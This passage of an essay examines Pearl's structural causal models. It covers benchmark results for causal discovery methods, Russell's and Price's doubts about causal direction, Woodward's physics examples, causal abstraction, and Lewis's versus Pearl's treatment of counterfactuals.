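The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues makes Cartwright's side of this precise. For every structural causal model, there is another that implies exactly the same observational data but gives a different result for some intervention. (The "almost all" in the theorem is needed only for the step from doing to imagining, not for this step from seeing to doing.) If any of the variables are associated, the second model can be one in which a single hidden factor controls all of them and none affects any other. If none are associated, the second model contains an influence that doesn't show up in the observational data.

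One of their examples shows how an influence can do that. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of patient:

| Kind | Gets the treatment? | Recovers? | Would recover if treated? | Would recover if untreated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no |
| B | no | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes | yes |
| D | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones, as we would expect if the treatment were useless. But treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. The records don't show this benefit because the only patients the treatment would help, kind B, never get it.

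Data can still narrow the range of possible answers to a causal question without contradicting the theorem. In this example, a quarter of all patients are treated and recover, and another quarter are treated and don't recover. Their outcomes would be the same if we treated everyone. So without assuming anything about the diagram, we can tell that treating everyone would produce a recovery rate between 25% and 75%.

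The theorem also doesn't rule out learning arrows from data if we assume faithfulness, which would exclude the model in the table. Bareinboim and colleagues say that it isn't a general impossibility result, and that with such assumptions one can often discover fragments of the diagram. The theorem doesn't help us decide whether to believe the assumptions. To decide that, we need to know how well methods based on them do in cases where the direction of causation is already known.

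### How well the methods do

Most tests use simulated data, which are a poor guide. Kugler and colleagues tested a method called FLOP, which picks at random among equivalent diagrams. On randomly generated diagrams with 50 variables, it beat a method designed to find every direction, even though the data suited that method's assumptions. This happened because random diagrams tend to contain many colliders, which leaves few directions to guess. On lines of 50 variables without colliders, FLOP still found which variables to join but guessed the directions, and the other method did better.

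*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems: 1,000 generated automatically, 100 modelled on processes such as running a hospital, and 100 built around scientific formulas. Each method was scored with F1, which is 1 if the method finds every arrow and draws no false ones. With only observational data, the best method scored 0.62, 0.63 and 0.52 on the three groups. PC, a standard version of the procedure we used on the lawn, scored 0.31, 0.33 and 0.22. A control that put the variables in a random order and ran regressions scored 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20. Methods that did well on one group often did much worse on another.

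Water flows downhill, so we know which measuring stations on a river affect which. For *CausalRivers*, Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025) collected readings taken every 15 minutes over five years from 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. They tested methods on small groups of connected stations in eastern Germany and scored them by AUROC, on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking of possible arrows gets 1.

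| Method | Three stations | Five stations |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether one station's past helps predict another's present | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Assume that the smaller river flows into the larger | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| PCMCI, which looks for independences over time | 0.65 | 0.65 |

So a rule that anyone could think of by looking at a map nearly matched the best method and easily beat a more sophisticated one. The rule works because it uses knowledge about rivers. The scores are also somewhat inflated, since each method used the settings that turned out to work best. Rivers are difficult for these methods partly because rain, a confounder, falls on several stations at once, and partly because the water's speed changes with its depth.

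For *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built a computer-controlled tunnel containing a coloured light source, rotating filters and light sensors, and checked its causal diagram with randomized experiments. A method that used only observational data found the strong, linear effects of the light source but did poorly on the nonlinear effects of the filters and on the effects of some weak extra lights. In a second device, a wind tunnel, a method for time series did about as well as guessing, although the data were of the kind it was designed for.

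More recent methods do better. Qiao and colleagues trained their network only on simulations, then tested it on observational data from the light tunnel. It found 62% of the arrows, and 89% of the arrows it drew were correct. For PC, the figures were 23% and 36%. The network did less well on 95 pairs of real measurements from various sciences, where it had only two variables to work with. It chose the right direction for 67% of the pairs, while a method that assumes linear equations and non-Gaussian noise was right for 51%, about the same as chance.

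Interventions can help a great deal. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) used 40,000 measurements of ten variables in the light tunnel, some taken under interventions. Without information about which variables the interventions had changed, its method found all 23 arrows but also drew four false ones.

*FADO* (2026) notes that when the computer sets every control in the light tunnel at random, nothing confounds the effects of the controls. A strong correlation can still be mistaken for an effect. One infrared sensor has a correlation of 0.90 with the outcome but no effect on it, and a popular tool for explaining predictions ranked that sensor as the most important variable.

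Even interventions may not help much in working out which genes affect which in living cells. *Livestock Multi‐Omics Integration* describes CausalBench, a test with over 200,000 measurements of cells in which researchers had interfered with particular genes. Methods that used the intervention data did not significantly outperform those that ignored it. Nobody knows the full causal diagram for these genes, so the scores depend on partial biological knowledge and statistical checks. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* mentions some likely difficulties with such data, including noisy measurements and interventions that work better in some cells than in others. Such uneven interventions fall well short of Pearl's surgery, which sets a variable to a chosen value.

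### When an association supports a causal claim

If two variables are associated, and not by chance, there is usually a causal explanation. X may affect Y, Y may affect X, or something else may affect both. The way we chose the records may also have created the association, as when we look only at people with high blood pressure.

To get from there to "X affects Y" without an experiment or any specific knowledge of the subject, we would have to defend all of these:

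- The variables we measured are ones that a causal diagram can describe, with no loops between them.
- The independences we found reflect missing arrows, not influences that cancel.
- We have enough data to distinguish a weak association from none.
- X affects Y in every diagram that fits, including diagrams with hidden causes if we can't exclude those.

Assuming a particular form for the equations can replace some of this, but then we have to defend the form.

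These conditions are plausible for a simple device with strong effects and plenty of data. They are much less plausible for cells, economies and human bodies, which are full of feedback, hidden causes and mechanisms that hold variables steady. Those are also the systems for which we most need a substitute for experiments. For them, it is reasonable to use an arrow learned from data to choose the next experiment, but risky to base a treatment or policy on that arrow alone.

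Researchers usually have some specific knowledge, though. They often know which measurement came first, and an effect can't come before its cause. Kugler and colleagues suggest that the usual exercise of finding a diagram without such knowledge may be artificial. Researchers who know that rain doesn't affect the season, or that small rivers flow into large ones, should use that knowledge and say that they have.

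## Whether causal direction belongs to the world or to the way we divide it

The arrows in a causal diagram run one way, but we can use the basic laws of physics to calculate in either direction. Bertrand Russell concluded that causes have no place in advanced science. If he was right, the arrows don't come from the laws, and we naturally suspect that they come from us.

### Russell's argument

In *On the Notion of Cause* (1912), Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" and wanted philosophers to stop using the word "cause". His main example is gravitation. If astronomers know where a set of bodies was at two instants, a formula gives their positions at any other instant, earlier or later.

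For a simpler case, suppose a puck sliding on frictionless ice is 2 metres from a wall after 1 second and 4 metres away after 2 seconds. We can use the same formula to calculate that it will be 10 metres away after 5 seconds and that it was at the wall at the start. Russell says that the future "determines" the past in exactly the sense in which the past determines the future, because each is a function of the other. The formula does not mark one position as the cause of another.

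He also attacks the principle "same cause, same effect". A penny in a slot machine normally produces a ticket, but an earthquake might upset the machine before the ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, we have to include in the cause everything nearby that could interfere, and a cause described in that much detail will probably never happen twice.

People might reply that causes determine their effects while effects don't determine their causes, since a man can die in many ways. Russell thinks this only reflects how we describe things. We describe the effect vaguely, as "death", and the cause fairly precisely, as "drinking arsenic". If the effect is instead the whole state of the world five minutes later, drinking arsenic is compatible with many different effects.

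Russell's slot machine example is a problem for anyone who thinks a cause is always followed by its effect. It is little problem for Pearl's account, because his equations include background factors that can represent disruptions such as earthquakes. Russell allows a loose sense of "cause" for sequences that are frequent enough, and admits that in that sense night causes day. Pearl's account avoids this conclusion, because floodlighting a town all night wouldn't stop the sun from rising.

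Russell also seems to have been wrong about how physicists talk. Pearl cites the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who noted that nearly every issue of *Physical Review* has an article with "cause" or "causality" in its title. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mathias Frisch argued in 2014 that theories such as classical electromagnetism make extensive use of causal concepts, which the interventionist framework captures. But physicists could use causal words even if their equations don't give causation a direction, so the argument about the puck still needs an answer.

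### Pearl's answer

Pearl imagines Russell objecting that we can rearrange Newton's law f = ma as m = f/a, yet nobody thinks that the ratio of force to acceleration causes the mass. Reading each equation as an assignment answers this algebraic objection, but Russell's own point was about time. We still need to know why we should treat the puck's later position as depending on its earlier one and not the reverse.

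Pearl's answer covers both complaints:

1. "A causes B" and "B causes A" are claims about two different altered models. One lacks the equation for A and the other lacks the equation for B.
2. Russell could object that there is only one model, which contains all the equations of physics. Pearl agrees that if we model the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Nothing is left outside to do the manipulating.
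3. But scientists rarely study the whole universe. They carve out a piece and treat the rest as background, which they summarize as boundary conditions.
4. The piece now has an inside and an outside, so we can talk about interventions from outside, and therefore about causes and effects.

Whether a variable is determined inside or outside a model can depend on the question. Governments have usually changed taxes in response to economic conditions, so a model of past data needs an equation for the tax rate. That equation no longer applies when an official asks what a tax rise would do, because the official is choosing the rate. Answering the official's question therefore requires a different model, even though the economy may be the same.

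Russell comes close to this idea. He says that "A causes B" describes the simplest kind of "practically isolated" system, one that we can predict without knowing what is happening elsewhere. The earth is isolated in this way for predicting falling bodies, but not for predicting tides. Unlike Russell, who wants outside events to make no difference, Pearl needs something outside the system that can change part of it.

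Pearl reasonably starts from how scientists work. In *Perspective Duality as a Physical Requirement*, Myrvold complains that philosophers of physics retreat to the fiction of studying the whole universe, when in practice any model includes only a tiny fraction of what is going on, even in a well-insulated system.

Pearl illustrates carving with a drawing by Descartes of a person's hand, eye and brain. He says the whole system is just particles obeying Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, which is symmetric. If we carve out the part around the object, the hand's movement causes a ray of light to change its angle. If we carve out the brain, the ray of light causes the hand to move. Pearl concludes that how we carve up the universe determines the direction of cause and effect.

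The example doesn't really support such a strong conclusion. Let H₁ be the position of the hand at one moment, L₂ the angle of the light just afterwards, and H₃ the position of the hand once the brain has reacted. The diagram is

H₁ → L₂ → H₃

Pearl's two claims are both true, and they are about different arrows. If somebody deflects the light with a mirror, H₃ changes and H₁ doesn't, however we divide things up. Here the division determines which arrow we look at, but it doesn't change the arrow's direction.

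### Changing the whole universe

On an interventionist reading, the claim that the state of the whole universe at one time causes its state at a later time means that changing the earlier state would change the later one. Pearl thinks we can't make sense of such a change, because nothing outside the universe could bring it about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Alexander Reutlinger's objection that we can suppose the universe was in a different state and use the laws to calculate what would have followed. The objection is awkward for Pearl, who says elsewhere that surgery is an operation on symbols and doesn't require anyone to be able to carry it out in practice. If so, it is hard to see why we can't perform it on a model of the whole universe. The encyclopedia notes that Pearl seems to rely on a stricter notion of intervention here than usual.

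Reutlinger (2012), in *Getting Rid of Interventions*, goes further and argues that if interventions need only be logically possible, we don't need them to explain what causal statements mean. He says we could just talk about what would have happened if things had been different, and interventionism would become a kind of counterfactual theory, like David Lewis's.

Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward both discussed Pearl's claim about the universe sympathetically in 2007, before Reutlinger raised his objection. In *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward (2023) responds to the proposal to replace interventions with Lewis's "miracles", small violations of natural law that make a counterfactual supposition true. He thinks it is unclear where to insert the miracles without already having causal information. In the barometer example, the miracle has to happen to the needle and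 not to the air pressure, so we need to know which mechanism moves the needle.

This is a good reply for barometers, but it doesn't help with the whole universe, where we replace the entire state at once and don't have to choose where the miracle occurs.

A better reply is that the calculation also works in reverse. Suppose the puck is the only thing in the universe and its speed is always 2 metres per second. If it had started 1 metre from the wall instead of at the wall, it would be 11 metres away after 5 seconds instead of 10. But we can also suppose that it is 11 metres away after 5 seconds and calculate that it must have started 1 metre from the wall. If such a calculation were enough for causation, the later position would also cause the earlier one. We can prevent this by letting ourselves set only the earlier position, but then we have assumed the direction of causation.

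So Reutlinger seems right that we can suppose a different universe, and Pearl seems right that we wouldn't find any one-way causation by doing so.

Having an open system, meaning one with an outside, may not be enough to supply a direction either. If a hand reaches in and stops the puck after 3 seconds, this changes the puck's position at 5 seconds but not at 1 second. That is the asymmetry we were looking for, but we still don't know why outside interference affects only what happens afterwards. Reutlinger (2013), in *Can Interventionists be Neo-Russellians?*, argues that the appeal to open systems fails. He then considers whether interventionists could get the direction from entropy.

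Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how mixed up things are. Cream spreads through coffee and never separates again, although the basic laws of physics would allow it to. The usual explanation is that our part of the universe once had very low entropy and has been getting more mixed up ever since.

### Whether it depends on who is looking

Price (2005) argues in *Causal Perspectivalism* that the concept of a cause depends on the viewpoint of an agent deciding what to do. When we decide, we treat the past as fixed and the future as open. We remember the past and can only guess at the future, and physicists and philosophers have traced this difference to the increase of entropy.

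*How do causes depend on us?* (Ismael, 2015) sets out Price's central argument, which concerns intelligent creatures in a region where entropy decreases in the direction we call the future. They would remember what we call the future and try to influence what we call the past. Where we say that A causes B, they would say that B causes A. Price thinks their view would be as valid as ours. "Cause" and "effect" would then depend on the speaker's perspective, as "local" and "foreigner" depend on which country the speaker comes from.

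Price uses another thought experiment to challenge the view that causal direction is objective. Suppose that a distant region is connected to ours only by two wormholes. If we send one clock through each, they come out running in opposite directions in time. Which events there we could use to influence which others would depend on the wormhole we went through. Someone who believes in an objective direction has to say that one route shows it correctly, and Price doesn't think we could find out which.

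*Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent* (Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel, 2021) describes a model of a non-human causal agent that obeys the known laws of physics, and uses it to explore the objection that, on a view like Price's, causal relations would have been different if humans had been different.

Woodward objects to the idea that we project causes onto a world that contains only correlations. If that were true, he argues, it would be "wasteful and gratuitous" for people and animals to have evolved to tell the two apart. Price replies that a concept can depend on our situation and still be extremely useful. A map of a town doesn't contain a "here", for example, but you can't use the map to get anywhere until you know where you are on it.

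Woodward also distinguishes three kinds of agent. The first notices only that its own actions have regular results. The second realizes that the same results follow when others act. The third realizes that the same relationship can hold in nature when nobody acts, as when wind shakes fruit from a tree that an animal could have shaken. Price accepts that this is an important addition to his theory, but he thinks that even the third kind of agent sees the relationship from a particular orientation in time.

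Ismael accepts most of what Price says about where causal direction comes from but thinks he is wrong to compare "cause" with "foreigner". Anyone who can use the word "foreigner" knows that it applies to different people in different countries, whereas people use "cause" well without suspecting that it depends on anything about them. When Ismael described the reversed creatures to students and friends, many had no strong opinion about whether causation runs backwards for those creatures, and the others disagreed with each other.

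Ismael prefers to compare causal direction with simultaneity. According to relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on a frame of reference, which we specify by a state of motion. This was a discovery about the world, not about the meaning of "at the same time", and there is a correct answer once we specify the frame. Ismael's equivalent of a frame, taken from Pearl's remarks on carving, is the choice of which variables to set from outside and which to let respond. We usually set the earlier ones because we want to influence the future, but Ismael says there is no formal problem with setting the later ones instead.

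That is true of the puck, but less clearly true of systems with some randomness. In the example of a die roll plus a coin toss, the noise is independent only if we write the equation forwards. So the two directions are not equivalent in the way that two states of motion are.

Price could reply that independent noise is a product of the low entropy of the past, and that his reversed creatures would find the opposite pattern where they live. This may well be right. But then the direction depends on how matter is arranged in a region, which makes it a local fact rather than a matter of perspective. In principle, visitors could discover it from records even if their own memories ran the other way.

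In *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, DeWitt (2026) defends the view that we identify causes through human concerns and practices, but that the causal relation itself is objective and independent of any agent's perspective. DeWitt argues that Price's positive argument for perspectivalism relies on an unacceptable premise, and that Ismael's view is compatible with this sort of realism.

Pearl's position is hard to classify. He told Carroll that physics contains no cause and effect, that we perceive direction "as an emergent property", and that he is trying to capture how people think, not how nature is constructed. This resembles Price's view, but Pearl doesn't think people can draw the arrows however they like, and he treats a wrong arrow as a mistake about the world.

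### The choice of variables

As in the lawn example, a causal claim can depend on which variables we include in the model. For the pill whose two effects on blood pressure cancel out, we have to include the hormone to show that the dose makes a difference.

Woodward has changed his mind about how to describe such cases. According to *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), he originally defined a contributing cause, one that affects the outcome along at least one route, relative to a set of variables. The dose would be a contributing cause relative to a set that includes the hormone, but not relative to one without it. In 2008 he removed the relativity, so that we can call something a contributing cause without naming a set. The paper prefers the original definition.

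Neither version makes causation a matter of opinion. Our choice of variables determines which question we ask, but the answer doesn't depend on who asks it. Suppose two doctors agree to consider the dose, the hormone and blood pressure, and one of them thinks the dose would have no effect on blood pressure if the hormone stayed constant. An experiment could show that this doctor is wrong.

This makes causation relative to something, but that seems harmless, since the distance to London also depends on the starting point.

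### Two cases from physics

If we could set any variable that appears in a law, we would find causes wherever there are laws. Under the stricter notion of intervention, which requires a coherent change to X that affects Y only through X, some laws do not yield causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes two examples from Woodward's work.

One is from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Its field equations link the stress-energy tensor, which describes the distribution of matter, energy and momentum, to the metric, which describes distances in space and time. We can put different values of stress-energy into the equations and calculate the corresponding metrics. On the permissive notion, this is enough to make stress-energy a cause of the metric.

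But we can't specify the stress-energy without referring to the metric. Density, for example, is mass per unit of volume, and the metric determines the volume of a region. Specifying a change to the stress-energy therefore involves the metric too, so the change can't count as an intervention that affects the metric only through the stress-energy. On the stricter notion, a law links the two, but neither causes the other.

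The moon and the tides are different, because we can describe the moon's being further away without saying anything about the oceans.

The other example is a pair of entangled particles sent in opposite directions. If experimenters measure both spins along the same axis, one is always "up" and the other "down". A conservation law requires the spins to cancel, so if we set the left spin to "up" in the equation, we can calculate that the right one is "down". By the permissive standard, the left spin causes the right one, and the right spin also causes the left one, since the law is symmetric between them.

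An experimenter can choose which axis to measure but not which result she gets. If she uses magnets to force the left particle to be up in all thousand pairs, the right one is still down only about 500 times. Physicists have proved "no-signalling" theorems, which imply that nothing she does to one particle changes the overall pattern of results for the other. So under the stricter notion, there is no causal relation. Most physicists agree, though philosophers still argue about it.

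| | Seeing the left spin "up" | Forcing the left spin "up" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the right spin is "down" | 1 | 0.5 |

These numbers resemble those for the barometer and the storm, but there air pressure explained the association. Woodward doesn't think we should treat the two spins as separate effects of a common cause. So the stricter notion gives a sensible result about what we can manipulate, but leaves the association between the spins without any of the usual causal explanations.

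I think the spins are the better argument for strictness, because experiments show that we cannot control one particle through the other. The argument about general relativity depends on how we define the quantities. It will persuade people who already doubt that the field equations are causal, but others could take it as a reason to loosen the definition of an intervention.

### When coarse variables inherit causal relations

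Dividing the world into variables also involves choosing how much detail to include. To find out whether a heater works, we measure the room's temperature rather than track every molecule. When we use coarse variables like temperature, we need some reason to think that an arrow between them reflects what happens at the finer level.

Researchers study this under the name "causal abstraction". *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives a general account of it. The account starts with a fine model, a coarse model and a rule, τ, that turns fine values into coarse ones. Making a change in the fine model and then applying τ to the result must give the same answer as applying τ first and then making the matching change in the coarse model.

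For example, suppose that a room has two heaters with outputs of A and B kilowatts, and that each kilowatt warms the room by 4 degrees. The fine model is

Rise in temperature = 4A + 4B

Let the coarse variable be the total output, H = A + B. The coarse model is then

Rise in temperature = 4H

Setting A to 1 and B to 2 gives a rise of 12 degrees, and so does setting A to 3 and B to 0. Both settings total 3 kilowatts, and the coarse model also gives 12 degrees for that total. The arrow from total output to temperature is as good as the arrows from the separate heaters.

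Now suppose that the second heater stands by an open window, so that each of its kilowatts adds only 2 degrees:

| A | B | Total output | Rise in temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

As with total cholesterol, the same total now gives different results, so no coarse equation in H can match the fine model. If we instead use the coarse variable K = 2A + B, the rise is 2K, which is correct for both rows. We are free to choose H or K, but whether our choice can match the fine model depends on the heaters and the window.

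This requirement is about the results of interventions. Lorenz and Tull also introduce a stronger requirement, that each mechanism in the coarse model correspond to an arrangement of mechanisms in the fine model. They don't yet know how often typical examples meet it. They also say that researchers don't agree on which of several closely related notions of abstraction suits which situation.

Mixing levels in one diagram can cause trouble. Lorenz and Tull mention work on racial discrimination in which this leads to a loss of modularity. In the heater example, a diagram might include A, B and H as if they were separate variables. But nobody could change A while leaving both B and H alone, because H is the sum of A and B.

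Abstraction can't settle Russell's complaint, because the coarse model can only get its causal direction from a fine model that already has one. This is still true when Lorenz and Tull extend their account to quantum circuits, since those circuits already have inputs and outputs. If the fine model is just a formula for a puck sliding alone across the ice, it has no arrows, so the coarse model can't get a direction from it.

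## What one has to believe exists to accept the account

A structural causal model contains functions, background factors and answers to questions about what would have happened, but someone can use it without believing that everything in it corresponds to something in the world. Pearl makes this point in his 2019 article on do(x). For example, the number of variables in a model may be prime without that being a feature of reality. For each part of the account, we can ask what would have to exist for it to be more than a feature of the model, and which uses of the account depend on that.

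### Mechanisms

Pearl's account requires that mechanisms exist. If nothing in the world makes the barometer needle respond to the air pressure, we can't predict anything by performing surgery on the equation for the needle.

Pearl's 2018 article on obesity treats such responses as real. He writes that the heart muscle responds to fat in the blood regardless of what we know. We can also postulate that a response exists without knowing its exact form.

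Pearl takes mechanisms as primitive, but this doesn't commit him to thinking that they are fundamental to the universe. Similarly, a cookbook author can use the word "heat" without defining it or thinking that heat is fundamental.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics who say that a counterfactual can't be "barely true". They think something that isn't itself counterfactual, such as a law of nature or a physical process, has to make it true, and that we could then explain causation in terms of that.

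Woodward, who wrote the entry, replies that this treats two expectations as one. Suppose patients with some disease would be more likely to recover if a doctor gave them a certain drug. We can reasonably expect biochemistry to explain why. The second expectation, which goes further, is that we could describe the biochemistry without implying anything about what would happen in other circumstances. For example, if we say that the drug blocks an enzyme, we imply that the enzyme would have been more active without it. Woodward thinks it is an open question whether anyone can describe laws and mechanisms without such implications. If he is right, we can believe in mechanisms without deciding what they ultimately consist of.

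### Background factors that fix every outcome

In a structural causal model, the background factors and the functions together determine everything that happens. Taken literally, this means that the mechanisms involve no chance, and probabilities only reflect our ignorance of the background factors.

In *Causality*, Pearl says he prefers this picture, which he associates with Laplace, to one in which causes merely change the probabilities of their effects. He gives three reasons. A function with a random input can reproduce any random mechanism. The picture is also closer to how people think, and we need it to define some common concepts, including counterfactuals about individuals.

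The imitation always works, but there is more than one way to do it. Suppose that researchers randomly assign a drug to half of a large group of patients, and 50 in 100 die whether or not they get it. Joe took the drug and died. Here are three explanations of the result:

| Explanation | Would Joe have lived without the drug? |
|---|---|
| The drug does nothing. Half the patients have a fatal form of the disease. | No |
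| Half the patients have a gene that makes the drug fatal to them. The others die unless they take it. | Yes |
| Nothing about the patients settles who dies. Each has a 50% chance, with or without the drug. | He would have had a 50% chance |

Repeating the trial wouldn't help us choose between these explanations, but finding and measuring the gene would. The first two explanations are structural causal models. To turn the third into one, we would have to add a background factor that determines each patient's outcome and choose whether it works as in the first row, as in the second, or in some other way.

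For a disease, we can reasonably guess that such factors exist, since patients differ in many ways that affect whether they survive. That guess is less reasonable for a radioactive atom, because on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, no hidden fact about the atom settles when it will decay. Pearl could still write "Decay = U" and let U be 1 with probability 0.5, but U would then be just another name for the decay.

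Entangled particles are a more serious problem. Some pairs of particles have spins that always come out opposite when physicists measure both along the same axis. If background factors fix in advance the result each particle would give on each of three axes, 120 degrees apart, then the two particles' results must be opposite on every axis. For example, if the left particle's results are "up, up, down", the right particle's must be "down, down, up".

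Now suppose that physicists measure the two particles along different axes, chosen at random. With only two possible answers for three axes, the left particle must give the same answer on at least two of them. For that pair of axes, the two particles give opposite results. So whatever the background factors are, the results should be opposite at least a third of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts a quarter, and experiments of this kind have agreed with quantum mechanics. (This is a simple version of a theorem that the physicist John Bell proved in 1964.)

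The argument assumes that the background factors don't depend on which axes the physicists choose, and that measuring one particle doesn't affect the other. We could drop the second assumption and draw an arrow from the choice of axis on the left to the result on the right. But nobody can use entangled particles to send a signal, so this influence would have to cancel out exactly in the overall results. Faithfulness, the assumption Pearl uses to learn diagrams from data, rules out exact cancellation.

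Pearl acknowledges in *Causality* that a few quantum experiments conflict with the deterministic picture, but says he wants to preserve and explain people's intuitions about causes. This is a good enough reason to use deterministic models for subjects such as lawns and hospitals, but it isn't a reason to believe that the world is deterministic.

### Whether every causal claim involves counterfactuals

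We can often do without the deterministic picture by giving each variable's probabilities for each combination of values of its direct causes, instead of a function. Pearl calls the result a causal Bayesian network.

Suppose air pressure is low on 30% of days, and storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. If someone pins the barometer needle to "storm", we delete the rule that links the needle to the pressure and keep everything else. The probability of a storm is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. To calculate this, we didn't need to assume that anything determines which low-pressure days have storms, or that there is a fact about what would have happened on a particular day.

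This matters to a dispute between Pearl and Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics who reviewed *The Book of Why* for the *Boston Review* in 2019. Maudlin liked most of the book but thought Pearl was wrong to put interventions and counterfactuals on separate levels. He imagines someone holding a Tiffany lamp over a stone floor while a fly buzzes around their head. They don't swat the fly, because they know the lamp will shatter if they let go. Having kept hold of it, they must accept the counterfactual "Had I let go of the lamp it would have shattered." Maudlin concludes that nobody can think about causes without thinking about counterfactuals.

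Pearl replied on his blog, in *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019). He agrees that we can express claims about interventions as counterfactuals, but says we don't have to if we only want population averages. He adds that the do operator can't express some counterfactuals, so experiments can't answer certain questions, such as whether a drug caused Joe's death.

In Maudlin's example, dropping a glass lamp on stone practically always breaks it, so we can infer from the general claim what would have happened to this lamp. In Pearl's drug trial, half the patients die with or without the drug, and we can't infer from that what would have happened to Joe. So Maudlin seems right that causal claims commit us to some counterfactuals, and Pearl seems right that they leave others open.

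### One counterfactual, worked out by Lewis's method and by Pearl's

David Lewis's theory also gives answers about individuals, but it assumes different things about the world. We can compare the two on a firing squad, an example of Pearl's that Vandenburgh discusses in *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*. A court orders an execution (C), a captain signals (S), shooters X and Y fire, and the prisoner dies (D). Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

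S = C
X = S
Y = S
D = 1 if X or Y is 1

Suppose that all of this happened. Would the prisoner have died if shooter X hadn't fired?

In Pearl's method, we first use the facts to work out the background conditions. The court gave the order, so C = 1. We then replace the equation for X with X = 0 and solve again. The captain still signals and Y still fires, so the prisoner still dies.

Lewis considers the possible worlds in which X doesn't occur and asks what happens in the one most like ours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his ranking of worlds gives the most weight to avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, then to matching the particular facts of our world over as large a region of space and time as possible, and then to avoiding small, local violations.

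| A world in which X doesn't fire | Violations of our laws | Exact match with our past |
|---|---|---|
| X's finger fails to move | One, small | Until just before the shot |
| The judge's hand fails to sign the order, so nobody fires | One, small | Until just before the order |
| The laws hold throughout, and the past was different | None | Never, if the laws are deterministic |

The first world is the closest. Shooter Y fires in it and the prisoner dies, so Lewis and Pearl agree.

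Lewis ranks worlds by similarity without referring to causes, since he hoped to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, and counterfactuals in terms of similarity between worlds. Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, quotes Lewis's view that if two worlds match in all particular facts, they also match in their laws and causal connections. On this view, causation is nothing over and above the pattern of particular facts.

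Pearl doesn't try to explain causation away. We told the model at the start that the shooters respond to the captain, and it could not have given us an answer otherwise. So Lewis needs possible worlds and a ranking of them, but no causal primitives. Pearl needs mechanisms but no other worlds. (Lewis thought that other worlds are as real as ours, though one can use his ranking without believing this.)

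Defenders of each theory can try to explain why the other works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Lewis's ranking, which looks rather ad hoc, works because it roughly picks out the relationships that survive interventions. Briggs mentions the philosopher Ned Hall's opposite suggestion, that causal models are a handy way to represent counterfactuals we already understand. The two theories usually agree about cases like this one, so these cases don't show which suggestion is right.

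### Where their logics differ

Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". Briggs shows that it fails when we extend Pearl's method to more complicated sentences. We can see how with the firing squad, again supposing that everything happened as planned:

1. *If X had fired, then if the captain hadn't signalled, the prisoner would have died.* The first "if" replaces the equation for X with X = 1. The second sets S to 0, which stops Y from firing. But X no longer depends on the signal, so X still fires and the prisoner dies. The sentence is true.
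2. *X fired.* This is also true.
3. *If the captain hadn't signalled, the prisoner would have died.* We set S to 0 in the original model. Neither shooter fires and the prisoner lives, so this is false.

Modus ponens would let us infer the third sentence from the first two. On Lewis's theory this inference can't fail, because X did fire, so the closest world in which X fires is the actual one and the first "if" changes nothing. Briggs notes that on the causal theory modus ponens fails only when the "then" part of a conditional is itself a conditional.

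By the consistency theorem, setting X to the value it already has leaves every other variable unchanged, but it changes the equation for X. So in Pearl's framework, what would have happened depends on the mechanisms as well as on the values of the variables. Lewis could reply that a shooter who fires regardless of the signal must differ from an obedient one in some particular fact that the model's five variables leave out, such as the state of his brain.

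Philosophers disagree about how to respond to the counterexample. Tyrus Fisher (2017) offers one response in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* explores replacing Lewis's idea of closeness with something that fits causal models better. Vandenburgh instead changes the theory of interventions. To suppose that X fires, he changes the background factors and keeps all the equations, so modus ponens holds.

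Vandenburgh's version also lets us reason from effects back to causes. Suppose nobody has fired yet. Many people would accept that if X fired, the captain would have signalled. This is false on Pearl's method, because surgery on X doesn't change what the captain does. It is true on Vandenburgh's, because the only way to make X fire without breaking an equation is to have the court give the order. It is no longer true if we add a background factor that allows X to fire without a signal. Vandenburgh cites experiments suggesting that people reason this way. These findings are a problem for Pearl if he wants to describe how people think, but not if he only wants to predict the results of interventions.

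### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid objected in 2000 that counterfactuals don't belong in causal inference. Pearl quotes him as saying that "we can never observe such [counterfactual] quantities" and can't check our assumptions about them, even though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. For example, if Joe takes a drug, nobody can observe what would have happened to him without it.

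Pearl distinguishes two kinds of empiricist. A pragmatic empiricist asks only questions whose answers we can test, but will use any tools to answer them. A dogmatic empiricist also wants every symbol and every step of the calculation to refer to something testable. Pearl thinks a strict dogmatist would have to avoid dividing by negative numbers, because nobody can divide an object into a negative number of equal parts. The pragmatist can use counterfactuals about individuals as long as they lead to testable conclusions about groups.

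This is a good defence of counterfactuals as steps in a calculation, but it doesn't help when the counterfactual is the conclusion. Pearl himself says that experiments can't tell us whether the drug caused Joe's death, so a pragmatic empiricist, as he describes one, apparently shouldn't ask. Yet Pearl regards such questions as the highest level of causal reasoning.

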